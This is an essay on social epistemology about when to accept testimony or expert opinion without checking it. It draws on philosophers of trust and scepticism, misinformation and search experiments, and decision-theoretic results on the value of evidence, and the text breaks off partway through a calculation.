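# When it is reasonable to accept an opinion without challenging it

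## What does it mean to leave an opinion unchallenged?

People learn most of what they believe about history, medicine, science and one another from other people, and they check very little of it. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge through one another, asks when this dependence is reasonable. Decision theorists study when checking is worth the time, effort and money, psychologists study how people decide whom to believe, and medical researchers measure what happens when patients ask a second doctor. In all these fields, to challenge an opinion is to ask whether it is true or whether its source deserves belief, and then to demand reasons, look at the evidence or consult someone else.

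A patient agrees to an operation after her surgeon examines her, looks at her scans and tells her to have it. She has not read the research on the procedure and could not interpret the scans herself. An engineer enters the spans, loads and materials of a building's frame into a structural design program, then puts the beam sizes it returns on the drawings without reworking the calculation.

Neither has done anything unusual, but the engineer could check any given beam by hand and chooses not to, while the patient could check very little herself, however hard she tried. The patient is also relying on a person, who has professional duties towards her and may have interests of his own, whereas the engineer is relying on software.

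Suppose the patient's brother complains that she refuses to challenge every opinion a doctor gives her. He could mean that she rejects a policy of challenging all of them, so she lets some pass, or that she is unwilling to challenge any. The readings differ in where the negation falls. If C(x) stands for "she challenges opinion x", the mild reading is ¬∀x C(x), "she does not challenge them all", and the severe one is ∀x ¬C(x), "she challenges none of them", plus her unwillingness to challenge any. Someone who questions ninety-nine opinions out of a hundred fits only the mild reading.

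Only the severe reading, on which a person challenges nothing, describes something that looks closed-minded. The philosopher Heather Battaly defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and a person who will challenge nothing has ruled out that engagement in advance. Someone who only rejects the policy of challenging every opinion has ruled out far less. Everybody rejects that policy in practice, so doing so is almost no evidence of either closed-mindedness or open-mindedness. A man may quarrel with weather forecasts all day and still refuse to hear any criticism of his favourite doctor. To judge whether someone is closed-minded, we need to know which opinions they leave unchallenged and what would lead them to challenge those opinions.

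That last condition is easy to miss because silence looks the same whatever the reason for it. The patient asks no questions at her appointment, but she would speak up at once if the consent form named the wrong side of her body.

### Testimony, deference and defeaters

Philosophers call what the surgeon gives her testimony. Roughly, the word applies whenever someone says something from which a hearer might learn, whether or not they are in court. Some philosophers equate testimony with assertion. A stricter account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes as influential, also requires the speaker to offer the statement as evidence, to have the competence or credentials to make it truly, and to be addressing an unresolved question. The surgeon meets all of these conditions. A beam size on a screen is harder to classify because it is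 doubtful that a program asserts anything, so "output" is the safer word for it.

To defer is to believe something because a better-placed source says so, not because one has judged the evidence oneself. Some early defenders of deference described this as believing without any evidence of one's own. Alex Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that this description depends on an unnecessarily narrow idea of evidence, since a reliable person's statement that something is so is itself evidence for it. A patient does not have her surgeon's reasons for thinking she needs an operation, but the surgeon's opinion gives her a reason to think so too.

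A blanket sceptic accepts no opinion, whoever holds it, until she has checked it herself. She may still have plenty of beliefs, provided she has done the checking. The ancient sceptics, by contrast, aspired, controversially, to live without beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*. They suspended judgement as they inquired (*skepsis* is Greek for investigation), but did not deny that knowledge could be found. Selective trust is the alternative to both blanket scepticism and credulity. It means accepting some sources on some subjects without checking, and withholding that acceptance elsewhere, for reasons one could give.

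Selective trust works only if a person can recognise when the reasons for it have failed. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief or for trusting its source. *Epistemic Defeaters* gives the example of being justified in believing that a bowl contains sugar until you taste salt in your coffee. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a new scan shows healthy tissue, the patient has a rebutting defeater for the surgeon's opinion that she needs an operation. If she learns that the clinic mixed up two patients' scans, she has an undercutting defeater, because she may still need the operation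 but the surgeon's opinion is no longer a reason to think so.

Some philosophers also count facts that the believer has never come across as defeaters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes someone looking at widgets (manufactured parts) under a blue light. If he does not know about the light, it can prevent his belief that a widget is blue from being knowledge, even if the belief is true, but it does not make him unreasonable. The same goes for a patient whom nobody has told about the mix-up. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In a much-discussed case, a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Suppose he then hears Tom's mother say that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. He now has grounds for doubt, but he loses them when he discovers that she is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin.

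Philosophers known as non-reductionists think a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless she is aware of something that counts against it (a defeater), though some add that she must stay alert for signs of trouble. Reductionists also require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. This requirement is hard to square with the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, since she seems justified in believing the answer although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. The difficult case for non-reductionists is a reader who believes an anonymous blogger merely because he is aware of nothing that counts against him, which seems gullible. The patient would also struggle to meet the reductionist's requirement, since most of her grounds for confidence in the surgeon (his qualifications, the hospital's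 name, what her own doctor said) came from other people's testimony. The engineer comes closer to meeting it if he has worked some beams by hand and got the same results as the program.

The surgeon may also have understanding that the patient lacks. Someone can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing hardly anything about why. Understanding involves grasping how things depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who understands engines, and so can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Likewise, understanding a system that produces answers means grasping how it produces them well enough to predict when it will work and when it will fail. Philosophers disagree about how readily one person can pass understanding to another by telling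 them something. The surgeon can tell the patient in one sentence that she needs the operation, but how well she then grasps his reasons depends a good deal on what she already knows.

### Relying on a source and trusting it

A person can rely on a source without trusting it. Richard Holton describes relying on something happening as making plans on the supposition that it will, which a person can do despite having doubts. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further ingredient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* shows that they disagree about what that ingredient is. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern discussion, looked for it in how people react to being let down. Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but if a friend who promised to wake her doesn't bother, she may feel betrayed, because she was counting on the friend's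 goodwill.

Requiring goodwill for trust is a problem, since a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. In her example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague who always brings too much lunch lets you eat the leftovers. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but you have no cause to feel betrayed if one day there are none, because the colleague never committed to feeding you. Karen Jones held more generally that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. If that is right, the patient may trust her surgeon, whereas the engineer only relies on his program, or perhaps trusts the people who wrote it.

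C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that these accounts describe one form of trust and miss another, which people place in ropes, phones and the ground as readily as in doctors. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but she inspects it before each step. On a pavement she thinks about other things. A novice climber tests the rope and keeps telling himself that it will hold, while an experienced climber concentrates on the climb without thinking about the rope. The novice may well have read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying, so the difference need not lie in the evidence. One training method has climbers jump off repeatedly until falling bores them.

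Trust of this kind is, in Nguyen's words, "an attitude of not questioning that X will P", where X is the thing trusted and P is what it is supposed to do. Trusting a source of information means not questioning the information it provides within some domain, so someone can trust a doctor about medicine without trusting the doctor about jazz. The attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first.

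A disposition to accept something without question can survive an occasional doubt. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend on all matters of film trivia, then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the casting of one film. The doubt is limited to that case, and the general readiness to believe the friend remains. Trust ends when any passing consideration is enough to reopen the matter. On this account, someone can also trust what they once questioned. The engineer may have spent a month testing the program before he stopped questioning it, and he may go on asking general questions afterwards. Nguyen's example is a researcher who studies how memory fails but accepts without question what she remembers having for breakfast.

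Checking each instance can be incompatible with trust. If I trust you to drive straight home and then follow you the whole way to make sure, I have stopped trusting you. But buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems compatible with trust, and so, plausibly, is an engineer's having a colleague review the finished drawings.

Nguyen explains why anyone would want such an attitude by starting from the limits of human attention. People settle on a plan for dinner and do not reconsider it at every small change of appetite, because constant reconsideration would leave no room for anything else. They also rely on remembered conclusions whose supporting reasons they have long forgotten, and no one could follow a long chain of reasoning otherwise. Trusting another person extends this treatment to someone else's conclusions. On this view, the patient who accepts the surgeon's conclusion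 is relying on the surgeon's deliberation, not skipping deliberation altogether.

Leaving opinions unchallenged also means that mistakes can go unnoticed. Nguyen describes gullibility as being too quick to accept things without question. Nguyen also notes that a patient who relies on a doctor relies on the researchers the doctor has read, their statisticians, the engineers who built their instruments, and others, without knowing where the chain ends. Software adds another difficulty because it can change without its users noticing, so an engineer who tested one version of a program may be trusting another.

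Many philosophers find it odd to speak of trusting the ground, and Nguyen concedes that some readers will take this as a metaphor. The word matters little for the engineer, who has stopped asking whether the beam sizes are right. Nguyen's definition does not settle whether he was entitled to stop. Under that definition, considerations that would ordinarily count against believing that X will do P are not enough to unsettle trust. It takes significantly stronger ones, though the definition does not specify how much stronger. This resistance is what saves the effort, but a dogmatist, who protects the beliefs he already holds, has it as well.

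### Who counts as an expert

Much of the advice about whose opinions to leave unquestioned amounts to "defer to the experts", which is unclear because "expert" can mean more than one thing. Worsnip distinguishes a status conception, on which an expert is anyone the public regards as an authority on a subject, from a reliability conception, on which an expert is someone with a track record of being right about it.

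Experts by status are easy to find, since a patient can read the surgeon's title on the door. But people with standing can be misinformed, biased by their politics or the sources of their grants, and sometimes dishonest, so it is a bad policy to always defer to them. Deferring to reliable people is much better but much harder. To check whether a surgeon's past recommendations were right, the patient would need to be able to tell which operations were really necessary without relying on the surgeon's word. A patient who could do that would have little need of the surgeon's opinion.

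Elizabeth Anderson thinks the difficulty is less severe. She holds, for example, that lay people can easily identify trustworthy experts on climate change. Worsnip replies that her criteria rest largely on status, and so will not persuade someone who believes that scientific institutions favour researchers with the approved conclusions. That seems right, but it does not show that the criteria are poor ones for a person who has no such suspicion. Whether non-experts have usable signs of reliability, short of checking the answers, needs separate examination.

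The word "expert", used without qualification, is best kept for people who are much more reliable than most on their subject. Public standing is a sign of this reliability, but it can mislead. Worsnip tentatively suggests a compromise, which is to treat someone as an expert if they have the public status and we lack strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This has the same structure as the non-reductionist's rule about testimony, since credentials create a presumption that defeaters can remove. The patient can act on this rule, but it protects her only to the extent that she would notice the surgeon's failings.

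## What would it cost to trust no one?

A patient who cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one might decide to accept nothing a doctor tells her until she has checked it herself. This would protect her from incompetent and dishonest doctors, but she would also have to check the surgeon's reading of her scans, then the trials that support the operation, and then whatever she had used to check those.

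### Believing more than one can check

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

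Hardwig argues that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it (facts or sound arguments that count towards its truth). It is enough to have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient may have no evidence that she needs an operation, but she has good reasons to believe that her surgeon has good reasons to think so. He trained for years, he examined her, and he has spent his career on this kind of question.

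Hardwig thinks a person can rationally rely on an expert even when she could not make the expert's inquiry, might never become able to, cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is and may not understand it. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of effort would get him the evidence for relativity, but he thinks his belief in it is rational anyway. If such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be too, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. A sceptic could accept that result, but it would be strange to rate a hermit as more rational than a cardiologist who trusts her pharmacist.

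Hardwig grants that a talented person might learn enough to stop depending on any given expert, but not on all of them. A few good questions might expose an obvious quack, but to find out whether her doctor is incompetent, a patient would generally need to know what doctors know. She can ask a second physician whether her doctor knows what he is talking about, but then she depends on the second physician, whom she has not checked either. If she refuses to rely on the second physician too, she is left with the beliefs she can establish alone, which Hardwig expects to be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

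So a person can be independent only on some questions, though she can choose which. Hardwig goes further, holding that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to experts she acknowledges unless she has grounds to suspect bias, bad faith or something similar. She may raise objections, but the experts must judge whether they are any good. The case against blanket scepticism does not depend on this stronger claim, because someone can admit that nobody checks everything and still give her own reasons some weight, though Michael Huemer has also argued for deference. Hardwig concedes that his advice fails when the best experts disagree, as official health bodies sometimes do. The layperson must then suspend belief or, if she can't, settle the matter on some basis that he admits is not rational.

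Hardwig argues that B's reasons are good reasons to believe p but not evidence for p, a claim many philosophers reject. The case for p, he says, is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before, and any sound chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence itself. He also imagines that another expert, C, has evidence against p. If B believes p only because of A, then only A's evidence counters C's, and B's reasons add nothing.

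Worsnip, by contrast, counts a reliable person's word as evidence. Neil Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, counts testimony as higher-order evidence, which is roughly evidence about what the evidence shows. Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask whose evidence is at issue. Suppose half the patients with these symptoms need the operation, and the surgeon recommends it to 90% of those who need it and 10% of those who don't. Before he speaks, the probability that this patient needs it is 50%. After he recommends it, the probability is

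(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

If evidence is whatever ought to raise a person's confidence, the surgeon's recommendation is evidence for the patient. It would add little for a colleague who had read the same scans equally well, and counting the scans and the surgeon's opinion of them as separate findings would count the same evidence twice. So Hardwig seems right that the recommendation adds nothing to the total evidence, but wrong that it gives the patient none. He thinks it matters little whether we call it evidence, as long as we grant that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. But it matters for a patient who trusts no one. She ignores evidence when she disregards the recommendation, and her confidence stays at 50%, though she may think she is only refusing to go beyond the evidence.

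### Acting without belief

Ancient critics objected more bluntly that a person who believed nothing could not act. Stepping out of the way of a wagon seems to require believing that a wagon is coming. This is the apraxia charge, from the Greek for inaction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is the most widely discussed objection to ancient scepticism. Vogt, in *Appearances and Assent*, separates it from the charge that sceptics have beliefs after all. Answering the first charge makes the second harder to answer, because the more easily a sceptic manages daily life, the more he seems to have beliefs.

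Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote the fullest surviving account of the Pyrrhonian sceptics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), they were skilled at opposing any argument with an equally convincing one. They then suspended judgement and, to their surprise, felt tranquil.

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Skepticism* (1996 translation), answers the charge by distinguishing how things appear from how they are. He grants that honey appears sweet and questions only whether it is sweet. Since people cannot be wholly inactive, he says, the sceptic follows appearances, which guide everyday life in four ways. Nature enables people to perceive and think. Feelings such as hunger and thirst drive them to eat and drink. Laws and customs lead them to accept, for example, that piety is good, and instruction in arts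 and crafts teaches them to work. Sextus claims to say all this without holding any beliefs about it.

Scholars disagree about how much belief this leaves the sceptic. Michael Frede thought that Sextus gave up only beliefs formed by weighing reasons, and kept those that strike a person or come from upbringing and practice. An apprentice carpenter, for example, can copy his teacher's way of making a table without holding that it is the correct way. Myles Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes thought that the sceptic has no beliefs at all. On Barnes's reading, a sceptic who says that a distant tower seems round is expressing an experience, much as someone who says "ouch" expresses pain. Barnes also compares teaching medicine to teaching someone to ride, since both can impart a skill without imparting beliefs.

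This helps the surgeon more than the patient. He sees signs of disease on the scan and can rely on his training to decide whether to operate, while she sees only grey smudges. Her feelings are not much use either, because pain doesn't show which treatment she needs and some dangerous conditions don't hurt. She has only custom left to follow. People in her society go to doctors when they are ill and mostly do what the doctors advise, so she has the operation.

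Sextus's reply does let her act, but only by going along with something she has not checked, so a blanket sceptic cannot use it. The reply also does not help her choose between good customs and bad ones such as bloodletting, which was customary for centuries. On Frede's reading, she may even believe the surgeon, but not because she has weighed the reasons for trusting him. That rules out selective trust, which she would need to tell a good surgeon from a bad one.

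Barnes and Burnyeat favour a reading on which she consents to the operation without believing that she needs it. This is possible, since people can rely on a plan while doubting it. But if the arguments for and against needing the operation seem equally strong to her, the pain, risk and expense may lead her to refuse, and she would then go untreated without having concluded that she was well.

### Options that doubt removes

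Even someone who only means to postpone a decision may lose the chance to make it. A tumour that a surgeon could remove in March may have spread too far to remove by September, but the patient would need years to learn to read the scans well enough to check the surgeon's opinion. Whether a quicker, rougher check would be worthwhile is a separate question.

In other cases no amount of time would help. Hardwig quotes the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layman who gets to use an observatory to test a claim in astronomy. He might well wreck the instruments before he observed anything. If he did manage an observation and it contradicted the science, he could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. The patient is in the same position if she gets her scans and sees nothing wrong with them. She learns almost nothing from looking, because the scans would probably look the same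 to her whether or not the surgeon was right.

Blanket scepticism also rules out anything that people can do only by accepting one another's work. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and then about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that mattered. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis.

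William Bugg, a physicist on the team, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have run the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Anyone who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have finished with an obsolete answer, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

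Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community rather than to any individual in it. On either account, a team of 99 people who trusted no one would have published nothing.

Surgery depends on the same kind of acceptance. The surgeon does not retest the patient's blood group, and the anaesthetist does not test the contents of the drugs. Surgical teams do check some things repeatedly, such as the patient's name and which side of the body to operate on, but they have time for this because they take so much else on trust.

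### Truths lost and falsehoods avoided

Most opinions matter less than a surgeon's, and what we lose by doubting them depends on how many are true. Suppose a person meets 100 claims, 95 true and 5 false. She then becomes more sceptical, and her acceptance rate falls by 10 percentage points for true and false claims alike. She accepts 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 fewer truths and 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 fewer falsehoods, so she gives up 19 truths for every falsehood she avoids.

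More generally, let t be the share of claims that are true, v the benefit of accepting a truth and c the harm of accepting a falsehood. Lowering acceptance equally for true and false claims is worthwhile only if (1 − t) × c is greater than t × v. The harm must be more than 19 times the benefit if 95% of claims are true, but only greater than the benefit if half are. In a spam folder where 95 of 100 messages are false, lowering acceptance by 10 percentage points loses 0.5 truths and avoids 9.5 falsehoods.

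The balance can also reverse when falsehoods are rare. Suppose a forager's companion is right 95% of the time when he says that a mushroom is safe to eat. She should still refuse to eat it on his word, because she gains only a supper if he is right and could die if he is wrong. But high stakes favour doubt only when believing a falsehood would do much more harm than missing a truth. The stakes are also high in surgery, yet a patient who wrongly accepts a surgeon's opinion has an operation she did not need, while one who wrongly rejects it may die of the disease.

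These sums assume that scepticism falls equally on true and false claims. Scepticism that fell more on false claims would do better. But if 95% of claims are true and all errors are equally serious, it would reduce errors overall only if it lowered the acceptance rate for false claims by more than 19 times as much as the rate for true ones.

Survey experiments in 2022, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, measured how attempts to make people more sceptical affect belief in both true and false claims. Some participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, while a control group saw neither. The posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, either in a familiar style or in a version the researchers had redesigned to avoid casting doubt on true claims. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two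 invented ones on a four-point scale.

In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered ratings of the false statements by 0.35 points and of the true ones by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered the two ratings by almost the same amount, 0.14 and 0.13. In Poland the same kind of coverage made people worse at telling true statements from false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant, and the redesigned versions generally did no better than the familiar ones.

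We can apply the same arithmetic to these results if we treat a point on the scale as equally important whether the statement is true or false. The American fact-checks would then do more good than harm only where more than about 23% of claims were false, and the ordinary news coverage only where more than about 47% were. These thresholds are rough because they rest on five statements and a single exposure. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects, including the harm, had disappeared.

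Emma Hoes (2026) raises the possibility of teaching people to recognise trustworthy content instead of warning them about harmful content. The base rate of true claims gives this some support. If 95 claims in 100 are true and people wrongly reject a fair number of them, there are more errors to correct among the true claims than among the false ones.

### Doing your own research

Warnings may make people doubtful without giving them a way to settle the doubt. Looking things up sounds better, and governments, charities and social media companies have encouraged it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They selected popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and asked both professional fact-checkers and members of the public to assess them.

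In the first experiment, with 3,006 Americans, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. In the second, people judged an article, searched online and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. The effect was similar when new participants assessed the same articles months later, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

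The fifth experiment used a browser extension to record what Google showed people, and searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Among people who searched about a false or misleading article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Aslett and his co-authors suspect the cause is "data voids", which are topics or phrases for which a search engine finds little except poor sources repeating one another. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for that phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. People who pasted in an article's headline or address were especially likely to see unreliable sites. Belief rose among people who got poor results but not among those who got good ones, though this comparison cannot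 prove that the results caused the increase.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Most of the gain was for articles from low-quality sites. In three of the five experiments, searching did not significantly raise belief in true articles from mainstream sites. Searching mostly made people more believing, unlike the warnings, which made them more doubtful of nearly everything.

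If 95 articles in 100 were true, a person who looked up all of them would accept 6.8 more truths and only 0.3 more falsehoods, based on the first experiment's figures. But most people look up what seems doubtful to them, and those articles are probably much more likely to be false. Searching adds more accepted falsehoods than accepted truths once more than about 56% of the articles are false on the first experiment's figures, or about 23% on the second's.

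The result is also less firm than the agreement among five experiments might suggest. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect lost statistical significance in two of the four studies they re-examined. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After searching the internet, its 104 participants lowered their average credibility rating for misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers had doubted the videos from the start. A search about COVID-19 in general may also turn up better sources than a search for a phrase that only one kind of website uses.

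Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, describe the slogan "do your own research" as a method of answering questions without depending on other people's answers. The earliest source they know of is Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who told his audience to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". Taken literally, his advice is blanket scepticism. Ballantyne and colleagues reply that doing your own research is like driving your car on your own highway. Even a competent researcher depends on training, instruments and feedback that other people provide.

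The evidence is mixed on whether people who praise independent research actually do it. Levy cites work on conspiracy forums and on groups opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, whose members spend much time on evidence and even hold tutorials in data analysis. Sedona Chinn, a communication researcher who appeared on the podcast You Are Not So Smart (2024), found that the more people valued doing their own research, the less likely they were to do it. Both may be right, since members of an active forum are hardly typical of everyone who praises independent research.

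Critics often say that these people exchange one set of authorities for another. The Prindle Institute's *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?* makes this criticism in response to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said as US health secretary that people should stop trusting experts and do their own research. The article is commentary, but some evidence fits the criticism. In the search experiments, people who looked up an article ended up reading other publishers. Some of the groups Levy describes ban links to outside interpretations of the data, so members depend on one another and on whoever compiled the figures.

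Laboratory research bears on the criticism less directly. *Conspiracy believers claim to be free thinkers but (Under)Use advice* reports two studies with 864 participants in the United Kingdom and Pakistan. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies used others' advice about as much as everyone else did, and participants did not always describe their own use of advice accurately. A later paper, *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026), found only a weak link between conspiracy thinking and a preference for first-hand evidence in a perceptual task. Self-described free thinkers do take advice, then, but these tasks don't measure whose advice they take about vaccines. *Searching for Truth* (Vital, Trémolière and colleagues, 2026) found that more analytic thinkers preferred official sources in a COVID-19 fact-finding task with 82 people.

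Changing authorities helps only if the new ones are more reliable, and beginners are badly placed to judge that. Ballantyne and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people with no training diagnosed patients from imperfect information about symptoms. They were cautious at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. More effort does not always correct such overconfidence. Amateurs have spent decades looking for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no such method exists.

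Levy nevertheless defends a kind of lay research. He thinks that on subjects with real expertise, a layperson who investigates to find out the truth will usually do worse than one who defers, but she may come to understand the subject much better. He compares her to a pupil testing Hooke's law in a school laboratory. If her results don't fit the law, the pupil should suspect her technique rather than the law, but she can still learn a good deal about springs.

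If she always blames herself, however, she will never catch the experts' mistakes, as laypeople sometimes do. Levy replies that her results should carry a little weight, so that many varied failures to confirm the expert view can eventually add up to evidence against it. He admits that he cannot say exactly how much weight they deserve, and that a person can give them too much without noticing. He also points to the AIDS activists, who had to rely on virologists to learn enough virology for researchers to listen to them. The activists then got researchers to include more people with the disease in their studies.

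People also have a practical reason to do their own research. Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we respond to people “doing their own research?”* points out that more than 100 million Americans face barriers to primary care, and that many others can't fit a year's worth of questions into a 15-minute appointment. Telling people to ask a doctor instead of searching does not help much if they can't get to one.

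Even a patient with an excellent surgeon has reason to read about her operation. UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023) argues that the main reason for patients to inform themselves is to relate medical expertise to their own preferences, values and history, which they often know more about than the doctor does. If she plays the violin, she might learn from an evening's reading that the operation sometimes leaves people with numb fingers. She can raise that with the surgeon, and perhaps choose a different treatment, while still taking his word for what the scans show.

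## When is one more check worth making?

The patient can take her surgeon's word for what the scans show and still ask him to look at them again before he operates. That would take a minute, and he might find a mistake. He could look a third time, or a tenth, but at some point he should operate, and decision theory gives a fairly exact account of when. Philosophers have also asked whether a person who keeps checking is making a mistake in her thinking or only wasting her time.

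### Free evidence

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that uses more of the evidence. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. He has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything we know about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, probability is a logical relation between statements, so both figures are correct. Yet we would much rather base our bet on the figure that uses everything we know.

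I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note in 1967. Good proved that an ideally rational agent never lowers the expected utility of her decision by making a free observation first. The expected utility of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

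The surgeon in the earlier calculation recommended the operation to 90% of the patients who needed it and 10% of those who didn't, and half of them needed it. Suppose that leaving the disease untreated does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary operation does 40. Without his opinion, a patient would choose the operation, because her expected harm would be 0.5 × 40 = 20 with it and 0.5 × 100 = 50 without it. If she follows his advice, her expected harm is 0.1 × 40 = 4 when he recommends the operation and 0.1 × 100 = 10 when he advises against it. He is equally likely to do either, so the average is 7, which is 13 units less than without his opinion.

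If the untreated disease did 1,000 units of harm, she would have the operation whatever he said. Even after he advised against it, refusing would have an expected harm of 100, compared with 0.9 × 40 = 36 for the operation. The average of 4 and 36 is 20, the same expected harm she faced without his opinion. Free evidence is worth nothing when it cannot change the decision, though it never makes the expected outcome worse.

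To state this generally, let H₁, H₂ and so on be the hypotheses, E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results of the observation, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Good's inequality is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the value of deciding without looking, which means choosing one act for all the results. Choosing separately for each result cannot do worse, because the agent could still choose the same act every time. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. If every state gets the regime that raises its income most, total income cannot be lower than under any single national regime. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent finds.

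All this holds on average, before the outcome is known. The surgeon will sometimes be wrong, and a patient may end up worse off for having listened to him.

The proof also assumes that the evidence is "free", so getting it must take no money or time and must not mean giving up other opportunities. The agent must maximise expected utility and update correctly, which means that after learning E her probability for H becomes her old probability for H given E. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), Graves extended the result to agents who are unsure what they have learned. Looking must also not change the thing the agent is looking at. An employer who reads a worker's private messages to check the worker's loyalty may make her disloyal. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions to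 find out why.

Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and at a glance you can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you wrongly think the number is probably even, just as you would think it was probably odd if it were even. Suppose someone sells two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Before looking, you would buy neither. After looking, you would buy the losing one, and since you can foresee this, you should not look.

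Good's proof fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and you cannot tell exactly which one you have received. Some philosophers would reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, or that a glance would make you more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. Ahmed and Salow think it is enough that the matter isn't obvious, because Good's theorem was supposed to be a platitude. The case is still contrived. A blurred view seldom favours the wrong answer systematically, and does so here only because odd and even numbers alternate.

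### Refusing to look

Lara Buchak has defended a broader exception. Orthodox decision theory requires an ideally rational agent to be neutral about risk. Buchak's theory drops that requirement, as Briggs (2015) explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality*. An agent in her theory starts with the value of the worst possible result and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. An orthodox agent uses the probability itself, while a cautious one might use its square, which gives less weight to improvements she may not get.

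Suppose such a cautious agent can have £50 for certain or take a gamble that pays £100 or nothing, and that she values every pound equally. Without more information, she would take the £50 because the gamble is too unlikely to pay. She can listen to a free tip, which has a 10% chance of being favourable. If it is, the gamble has an 80% chance of paying, and she will take it because it is worth 0.8² × £100 = £64 to her. Otherwise she will take the £50.

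Looking ahead, she sees that if she listens she has a 98% chance of getting at least £50 and an 8% chance of getting £100. She values that at

0.98² × 50 + 0.08² × 50 = 48.34,

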